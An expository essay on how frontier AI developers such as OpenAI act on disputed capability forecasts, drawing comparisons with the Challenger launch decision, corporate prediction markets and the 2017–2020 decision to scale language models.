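# How frontier AI developers act on disputed capability forecasts inside their organisations

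## What a disputed capability forecast is and who acts on it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They order computers before training a model and plan safeguards before seeing what it can do, so they depend on capability forecasts, which are predictions of what an AI system will be able to do, by when, or at what scale of training. A forecast is disputed when informed people in the same organisation disagree about it at the time a decision is due. Colleagues can disagree for years about where the technology is heading without consequence, until someone has to sign a chip order or set a release date.

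### From training run to release

Developers build a model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Staff track progress by the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and 0.69 means about 50%.

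The next phase is elicitation, in which developers use prompting, tools or further training to try to bring out what the model can do. One form of further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that pretraining creates the abilities, many of them hard to predict, and elicitation then draws out particular ones.

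Developers test models while developing them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated tests at OpenAI and Google, as well as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards. A developer may also deploy a model internally, meaning that its own staff use the model before the public does, or without any public release. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a different protection for each stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse at scale after release.

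The UK's AI Security Institute says in its statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer may therefore need its forecast before a training run, when there is no finished model to test.

### Kinds of forecast

The most precise kind of forecast is an extrapolated loss, which developers get from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. On OpenAI's own code, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Forecasters can also predict a single run's later loss from its early loss. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model was given the early loss curve and configuration of a very small model.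 Its median forecast was off by 0.045 on average, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value. With the curve alone it was off by 0.58, so the curve roughly halved the error and the configuration removed most of the rest.

A benchmark forecast predicts a score on a fixed set of test tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated task accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with roughly half the error of existing methods.

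Other forecasts concern danger. A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking levels of capability to required safeguards, and a capability threshold is a level at which stronger safeguards are required. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's top threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that threshold.

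Developers also forecast when they will have an automated researcher, an AI system that does AI research itself. The page for *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, an interview with Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025), calls this OpenAI's "bigger bet". Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happens, loss curves fitted to earlier years will be too pessimistic. Finally, a forecast of demand for a product depends on a guess about the model and a guess about customers, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

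### What insiders disagree about

People who agree on how loss has fallen so far may still disagree about whether the trend will continue. Pachocki points out that text has some irreducible randomness, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. The curve would flatten near that floor, but he expects smaller reductions in loss there to bring larger leaps in ability. One colleague could therefore read a flattening curve as a sign that progress has stalled, and another as a sign that the big jumps are close.

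Even when everyone agrees on the loss a model will reach, it may be unclear which abilities the model will have. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that strong cybersecurity and mathematics would appear where they did, and of the next window he says "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Research from 2026 is mixed on how well loss predicts capabilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* calls loss "poorly aligned with downstream capabilities". When the researchers ranked reasoning models from different families by loss, the rank correlation with actual performance was 0.36, against 0.81 for their own measures (1 would be a perfect ordering). In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), however, runs with different model sizes and data strategies all fell on a single curve, so loss alone predicted performance.

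The two views conflict less than they seem to. The single curve comes from one group's own runs, and the group replaced accuracy with a loss on the correct answer for benchmarks where small and medium models score near chance, including mathematics and programming. Pachocki concedes that reasoning models owe part of their skill to methods whose effects do not show up in loss. Loss is probably a better guide to capability within one developer's series of models than across developers. There is no curve for forecasting an ability that no earlier model had.

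People also disagree about elicitation, which is how fully a model's abilities are drawn out. Studies cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that models trained with similar compute vary widely in performance because later training draws out their latent abilities to different degrees. The paper therefore estimates the upper end of the performance models reach with a given amount of compute, since a forecast of the average would miss what good elicitation adds. Inside a company, people argue about whether a model failed a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time.

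People may also disagree about what counts as having the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tried to predict when small language models learn to copy patterns from earlier in a text. The researchers had defined the event in advance as reaching half of each run's maximum score, but one outlier late in training made that definition unworkable, and they switched to absolute criteria. One model later lost much of the skill, falling from 0.93 to 0.36 on one measure. Company thresholds leave even more room for disagreement. OpenAI's finding on Astra concerns what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and staff can argue about which tools are the right ones.

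### Investing and relying

Developers make two kinds of decision based on these forecasts. In a decision to invest, they commit money, compute or people to a capability that may never arrive. In a decision to rely, they act on a judgement about what a model can or cannot do, for instance by releasing the model without a certain safeguard.

OpenAI's work on reasoning models was an investment of this sort. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled in a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that the company had committed to the work more than two years earlier and that the decision was "very unpopular" at the time. Pretraining and the training that followed it were both working, and colleagues saw little reason to invest in something else. If the work had failed, OpenAI would have lost the compute and time it had put in. By contrast, when a developer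 wrongly relies on a finding that its model cannot break into computer networks, much of the harm falls on other people.

Teams also have opposing incentives. A high estimate of future capability helps a team that wants a budget and hinders a team that wants to ship. Someone who honestly gives both teams the same forecast could seem optimistic to the first and obstructive to the second.

### When a precaution pays

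Weather forecasters have a rule for acting under this kind of doubt, called the cost-loss model. Let p be the probability that the capability arrives (or is already there), L the loss if it does and the developer is unprepared, and C the cost of acting. A developer that acts incurs C whatever happens, while one that does nothing loses p × L on average. The developer should therefore act if p × L > C, that is, if p > C/L.

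Suppose L = 20, in any unit, and a sceptic puts the probability at 10% while their colleague, a worrier, puts it at 60%.

| Cost of acting (C) | Break-even probability (C/L) | Sceptic's expected loss | Worrier's expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 12 | Both act |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 12 | Only the worrier acts |

They disagree by the same amount in both rows, but the disagreement blocks a decision only in the lower one, where the break-even point falls between their estimates. An engineer who finds a cheaper safeguard can therefore settle the decision even when more evidence about the model would not. Real safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

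The table assumes that the precaution removes the whole loss. If it removes half, then at C = 1 it reduces the sceptic's expected loss by 1, which only equals C, so the sceptic has no reason to take it.

Mayes and Livezey (2006), in *Value of climate forecasts in simple decision-making process*, stress that the rule depends on perfect application over a large number of cases. A developer decides about a particular new model only once, whereas a fruit grower faces frost every spring. Course notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that ignoring a small chance of catastrophe may be ruinous even when that chance is below the break-even point. It therefore helps to know the spread of possible losses as well as the average, and Stephenson derives formulas for both.

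Roulston and Smith (2004) assumed that people become less willing to heed warnings as false alarms accumulate, and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then be higher than C/L. Raising the threshold helped most when highly confident forecasts were fairly common and users were moderately intolerant of false alarms. People likewise become less willing to heed a safety team that objects to every launch. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to decisions that can be postponed. Whether waiting is better depends on the value of deciding early and how fast the forecasts improve. A developer that expects much more informative test results next week has a reason to wait if a week's delay would do little harm.

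### Who has to prove what

Suppose staff can only narrow the probability p to between 10% and 60%. If they must prove danger, say by showing that p exceeds 90%, they cannot, so the developer does not add the safeguard. At C = 1, it then accepts an expected loss of between 2 and 12 to save 1, although both the sceptic and the worrier would have added the safeguard. If staff must instead prove safety by showing that p is below 5%, they cannot do that either, so the developer adds the safeguard. At C = 10, it spends 10, which wastes 8 if the sceptic was right. When evidence is thin, requiring proof of danger therefore favours the launch and requiring proof of safety favours the safeguard, even if nobody changes their mind about the model.

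Safety frameworks contain both kinds of burden. A rule-out is a finding that a model is below a capability threshold. If staff cannot make one, the developer may treat the model as past the threshold anyway, which is a precautionary designation. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI*, that in December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. By September 2026, the company was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular use of a model is safe enough. OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational", so the burden has shifted further in its stated principles than in what it can yet demonstrate.

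### Who decides

Founders and the chief executive set the strategy and usually have the last word. Research leads decide which ideas to pursue, and whoever allocates compute decides which of those ideas are properly tested. At OpenAI, the same people do both. Chen said that he and Pachocki rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, and that they use the ranking to allocate compute. Each project's rank is a kind of capability forecast, even if nobody writes down a probability. Chen also said that staff try to get processors through "backroom deals", and that exploratory research uses more compute than training the models OpenAI releases.

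The safety team, whose job is to predict, measure or reduce harm from the developer's own models, draws on the same pool of compute. Jan Leike, who had helped lead an OpenAI safety team, wrote after resigning in 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and five unnamed sources backed his account to Fortune (2024). The shortage affects forecasts as well as research, since a team with little compute can do less elicitation and will have weaker evidence when it objects.

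An advisory committee may sit between the safety team and the chief executive. OpenAI's committee can only recommend a course of action, such as approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership "can approve or reject" these recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. On paper, a safety team's prediction is therefore advice that the people running the business can overrule.

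### What the evidence can show

Company reports give the fullest account of what a developer concluded, but they are the weakest source on who disagreed. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that risk reports often contain things embarrassing to their publishers, but doubts that any reporting rule would be hard for a determined company to game. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's loss figures, which come from its internal code. Outside evaluators help only in part, because most disputes over forecasts take place in discussions with employees, which evaluators may be restricted from reporting. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four groups that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026, says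 it may not publish information based on such discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has declined.

Court exhibits are valuable because they preserve what people wrote before they knew the outcome, but lawyers choose them to win a case. Drew reports in *Greg Brockman's Rough Day* that Elon Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman, OpenAI's president, about his financial stake in the company and its business partners. A record assembled that way may contain a lot about money and motive but little about who predicted what.

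Leaks reveal disagreements that companies keep quiet, but readers cannot assess the sources. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Spending is harder to fake, but a large order for chips does not show how likely the buyer thought success was, because even a 10% chance justifies a large outlay if the potential return is large enough.

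Interviews suffer most from hindsight. Chen says of the reasoning bet that "right now it seems obvious", but anyone who describes it today knows how it turned out. Interviewers also ask about the bets that worked. Outsiders know of a handful of the roughly 300 projects on OpenAI's list, and the success of one unpopular idea doesn't show how many others failed. Warnings have a selection problem too, because if a developer takes a precaution and nothing happens, the record looks the same whether the precaution worked or the danger never existed.

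## How other organisations handled disputed forecasts

Engineers and sales departments argued over forecasts long before AI developers did, and some of their disputes are better documented. The fullest record is of the argument over whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers questioned the people who had argued about the launch the night before. It also had the charts they had faxed to one another, which could not be revised after the outcome was known.

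### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. The first ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the second was a backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They predicted the cold would harden the rubber rings and thicken the grease around them, so the first ring would seat too slowly and the backup might fail to seal. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Bench tests had reassured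 him about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but he worried that the cold would delay sealing into the next 160 milliseconds, when the backup was less likely to work.

The engineers had little data. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past the first ring in both boosters, leaving jet-black grease behind it. But soot had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly had inspected the hardware and thought the colder flight was plainly worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold rubber springs back.

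At 8:45 that evening a teleconference connected Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, backed him. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, rejected the reasoning. By his own account, he objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under it. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled, or "somewhat appalled" as he remembered it, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

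Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's senior manager there, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly went back to his photographs, but both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. They reasoned that rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them, and that the backup ring would be in position if the first one failed. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The next morning the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster failed.

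### How the burden moved

Before earlier launches, Marshall had made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers couldn't have proved this. Five of the seals held even on that cold morning, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. The managers were asking for certainty when the engineers were forecasting a higher risk. Because the engineers now had to prove that the boosters weren't ready, the lack of data below 53°F counted in favour of launching.

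The managers disputed parts of this story. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and Hardy said anyone had been free to speak. They all testified after a disaster and had reputations to protect. Lund shifted some blame to Marshall in his testimony, but he also admitted a serious lapse of his own, and Boisjoly described the reversal in much the same way.

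### What senior officials knew

None of the senior NASA officials in charge of the launch heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had decided not to take it higher. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas that would delay the ships recovering the boosters. He didn't mention the seals, which he considered a lower-level issue that his team had resolved. Four top officials told Rogers they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known.

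Information about the seals had gone unreported since long before that night. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the joint for six consecutive flights without Aldrich or Thomas knowing. The booster project also filed no anomaly reports on seal erosion, because it did not class erosion as an anomaly.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time a shuttle came home safely with a scorched seal, the next scorched seal looked more acceptable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She also argued that the division of labour and the reporting rules kept each group from seeing what the others knew, even when nobody meant to hide anything. In her account the managers followed the rules as they understood them and did not knowingly gamble with lives. The commission judged the managers more harshly,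 concluding that they "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, in the words of *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall.

Charles Perrow, who also studied accidents, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was due to power. The testimony about the break in the teleconference supports Perrow. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching, and the Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan's explanation is more convincing for the preceding years. Even Boisjoly testified that his bench tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in ordinary weather, although he knew that hot gas was eroding the seals.

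### Betting markets inside firms

Some companies have tried to bypass the management hierarchy with prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. An employee who thinks a project will be late can bet on a delay without having to persuade a manager.

Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, ran twelve such markets between 1996 and 1999, which Chen and Plott describe in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002). The company chose participants from marketing and finance who were likely to have relevant information, and added about five people from its laboratories, who had little, to keep trading active. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market, at lunchtime and in the evenings for a week. For most markets, the researchers divided possible sales into eight to ten ranges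 and sold a contract on each, so the prices gave a probability for each range.

The market's forecast was closer to actual sales than the official forecast in six of the eight cases where both existed. For one product, actual sales were 220, the official forecast was 249 and the market's was 230. The overall gain was modest, with an average error of about 20% for the market and 22% for the official forecast, and in the worst case both overshot by more than half. In all eight cases, actual sales fell on the same side of the official forecast as the market's forecast did. That would happen by luck once in 256 tries if the cases were independent, but they probably weren't, since the company ran six of them within two months.

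Intel tried a related betting system to forecast its own sales. The system beat the company's official forecast 59% of the time at short horizons, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*.

The largest study is by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, who obtained trading data from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a basic-materials conglomerate. (The third firm is anonymous in the final version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015).) The three companies set up their markets differently:

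| Company | Who could trade | Main subjects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Quarterly company goals | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter |
| Ford | Staff in relevant departments | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Lottery for $100 gift certificates |
| Koch | 58 invited employees | Commodity prices, the economy, politics | Publicity for the best traders |

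Ford gives the best test of prediction markets against experts, because it employed experts to forecast weekly sales and took their numbers seriously. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical error was about 13% smaller. With only six car models and 13 weeks of data, a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Koch also beat experts, but those experts supplied their figures when setting up the contracts, probably with less effort than Ford's.

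Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether colleagues would finish projects on time. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on good outcomes. New recruits did too, perhaps because they mistook goals for forecasts (Google advised setting goals that staff would meet 65% of the time). Mood also affected prices. When Google's share price rose by 2% in a day, the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades, so there may have been far fewer independent opinions than trades.

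The optimistic bias in Google's market had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years studied. Traders with good records profited by betting against the optimists, while those with poor records tended to stop trading. Koch's market showed almost no bias from the start. Ford's market on new features was badly overoptimistic, but the usable data cover only 15 days, too few to show whether it would have improved.

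### Why the forecasts went unused

According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson answered the claim that corporate prediction markets work well by pointing out that the companies had shut theirs down. Hanson had built what was probably the first corporate prediction market in 1990.

Managers sometimes acted on forecasts from internal prediction markets. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders gave the next attempt poor odds. A senior manager told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", changed the search, and filled the post that quarter. Ford dropped plans for an in-car vacuum cleaner and a branded bicycle carrier after employees bet against them. Ford's market tended to be too optimistic, so a low price was probably more trustworthy than a high one.

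*The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, by Schwarz, describes few such cases. Google ran its first market from 2005 to 2011 as a trial for a public product, and dropped it after failing to get past American gambling law. Its closure is therefore little evidence of whether managers found it useful. Google's second market, which Schwarz built, provides better evidence. It opened in 2020 and attracted about 15,000 employees, and Schwarz then spent almost three years trying to interest managers in it.

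He offered to improve the forecasts Google used to buy computers, power and land for data centres, where an overestimate could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that a betting market would be more accurate. But hundreds of people made or used those forecasts, and managers earned more credit for making the process transparent and easy to adjust than for making it accurate. The process also determined which parts of the business would get scarce computers, and a betting market might have disrupted that allocation. Hewlett-Packard's official forecast also had a second use, in setting sales quotas and pay.

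Secrecy was another obstacle. At Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, Schwarz collected engineers' predictions about safety measures. A vice president told him that the predictions would help divisions share information, then said that the vice president's own division was trying to restrict that information. Managers may also not want a probability of failure published, because it takes away their excuse if the project fails. Schwarz also blames himself for promoting accuracy to people who had bigger problems.

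### Markets at AI developers

Little seems to be public about forecasting markets at AI developers. In 2022 Schwarz and the leads of Google's language-model teams ran a prize contest in which employees bet on technical milestones and on when Google would put the models into its products. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months into the contest. Schwarz recalls that management was far more surprised than employees close to the technology. The contest had not helped because its questions were about Google's next model and email service, while executives needed to know about OpenAI's next model and Microsoft's email service. He thinks questions about competitors would also have been easier to ask, since no manager inside the company has to defend the answer.

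Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced at a conference in 2024 that the company had started an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". Schwarz gives no accuracy figures for either project and no example of an AI developer changing a decision because of one.

### Four mechanisms

The first mechanism is who bears the burden of proof. In a later case, whether work stops or goes ahead when staff answer "we don't know" would show who bears it. If two developers put the burden on opposite sides but made the same decision on similar evidence, the burden would matter less than it seems to have at Thiokol.

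The second is what the decision-maker is told. Better reporting could have helped only with Aldrich, who never heard the engineers' objection, because Mason heard it repeatedly and overruled it. Even an accurate report can leave out the dispute. Thiokol did recommend launching, but anyone told only that would have assumed that its engineers agreed.

The third mechanism is a record of whose past forecasts came true. Google's traders had one, but nobody on the Challenger teleconference had a comparable record for Boisjoly or Mulloy. Keeping such a record requires dated predictions with clear outcomes, and a successful warning can prevent the outcome that would have shown it was right. If NASA had waited for warmer weather, Boisjoly might never have been able to prove his warning correct.

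The fourth is what forecasters gain or lose by speaking. Thiokol's managers risked displeasing their main customer, and a salesperson whose quota depends on a forecast has a reason to keep it low. Google rewarded accurate forecasts through a raffle, but the prizes came to only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, which is small compared with the value of a career. At an AI developer, the people who know most about a model may also have their pay and standing tied to its release.

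## 2017 to 2020: the decision to train ever larger models

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Over the next three years, AI developers had to decide how much to spend on making transformers bigger. Some researchers held the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks trained on more data would keep gaining general abilities with little change to the method. The independent writer Gwern Branwen defended it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), while admitting that it was unpopular. Most researchers thought that general abilities would require more elaborate designs and cleverer algorithms.

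Staff at the leading labs disagreed about scaling. The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which relies heavily on interviews, gives the fullest account of the argument inside OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was keen to test scaling. Many of his colleagues doubted that a system trained only on text would get far, and began to reconsider when they saw GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019. Dario Amodei, who oversaw safety research, didn't think scaling language models would be enough on its own to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, but he came to think it might be the fastest route.

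After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, argued for training one giant model. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling. Branwen, judging from outside, thought DeepMind's leaders, especially chief executive Demis Hassabis, expected to build general intelligence from separately invented parts modelled on the brain.

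### What the scaling law predicted

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave believers in scaling a formula. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Loss fell along smooth curves as they increased model size, data or compute. When compute is the only constraint and developers spend it on a model of the best size, the law is

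L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Multiplying compute by k therefore multiplies the loss by k^−0.05.

| Increase in compute | Loss multiplied by | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.966 | 3% |
| 10 times | 0.891 | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 0.708 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.501 | 50% |

The exponent in these scaling laws is so small that developers pay a great deal for each reduction in loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives this as the reason careful budgeting matters. It treats the laws as local empirical models, since different experiments can produce different slopes.

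A 29% reduction may not sound like much for a thousand times the compute, but the paper's constants give a sense of what it buys. Researchers measure training compute in petaflop/s-days, one of which is a million billion operations a second for a day. At 3.64 petaflop/s-days the formula gives a loss of about 2.49, and at 3,640, which is roughly what GPT-3 used, it gives 1.76. The average probability that the model assigns to the correct next token then rises from about 8% to about 17%. (The exact figures depend on the text and on how the researchers divide it into tokens.)

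The law does not predict what a model can do at 17% that it couldn't do at 8%. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies produced it.

The researchers also expected the law to fail eventually, because loss cannot fall below some minimum. They found that two of their formulas contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, OpenAI's next big model, used about a third of that compute.

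Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, and saw at most a slight departure from the trend. This surprised Branwen, even though he supported scaling. He had thought that results from other large models showed the curve starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. OpenAI later used curves of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss.

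### The abilities nobody could predict

The GPT-3 team treated its forecast of abilities as a hypothesis. The forecast concerned in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. GPT-2 had been poor at this, scoring only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues reasoned that because loss improved smoothly with scale and tended to track performance on many tasks, it was "plausible" that in-context learning would improve too.

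OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions and 71.2% on TriviaQA, a trivia test, where it beat systems trained specifically for the task. Despite its size, it did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

One result shows why small models were a poor guide to larger ones. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the researchers tried presenting the task as a series of fill-in-the-blank examples. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, to 86.4%. A researcher who had tried the format only on the smallest model would have concluded that it reduced accuracy.

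Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who were sceptical of relying on scale, had recently used the same test as evidence. They noted in 2020 that doubling model size had gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, and argued that vastly more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous record by 8 percentage points without being shown any examples of the task, and by 18 when shown some. OpenAI had made it ten times the size of the largest comparable model, whereas Bisk and colleagues had considered only a single doubling. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tests, so their broader doubts about scale remained plausible.

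### How OpenAI approved GPT-3

Part of OpenAI's interest in larger language models came from safety research. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams began training AI systems on human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values", which the first GPT model was not. He and Alec Radford, who had built that model, worked together on GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Amodei gave this account before GPT-3 existed, so GPT-3's success can't have influenced it.

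Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, at a time when ten chips were a luxury for a doctoral student at a top university. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once to train a single model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that this would work. Others argued for scaling up gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. They could have agreed with Amodei about where scaling would lead and still objected to scaling up so much at once.

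Amodei had the support of the people who could approve the plan. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, who became chief executive in 2019, wanted to make the largest bet possible. Brockman, at least, did not need much confidence in the forecast, because a record-breaking model would attract attention even if it performed worse than expected. OpenAI also trained the seven smaller models, so its researchers could still see how performance changed with size.

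OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be misused and was releasing it in stages, and a much larger model could make the danger worse. Hao reports that Amodei saw this danger as a reason to scale as fast as possible, so that OpenAI could gain a lead over others and then hold back the release. Altman agreed, and the company thus accepted its safety staff's prediction of danger and used it as a reason to invest. Soon afterwards it promoted Amodei to vice president of research.

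Branwen cites an estimate of about $5 million for the training run. If success was worth $100 million to OpenAI, a 5% chance of success would have been enough to break even on average. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the value of the chips to other projects. Brown and colleagues wrote that a bug had left some test questions in the training text and that retraining to fix this would have cost too much. They also wrote that they had used "part of" Microsoft's cluster, so Amodei may not have got every chip he asked for.

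### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft's executives doubted OpenAI for years before paying for that cluster. Some of their emails became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and many more through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case and cautions that they are a partial record selected to support his claims.

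OpenAI's first computing deals were small. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. That month Altman told Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years.

The requests soon grew. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Altman predicted it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI", and sought discounts that Sherwood News puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, said the cost ruled out the deal, and OpenAI took the project to Google instead.

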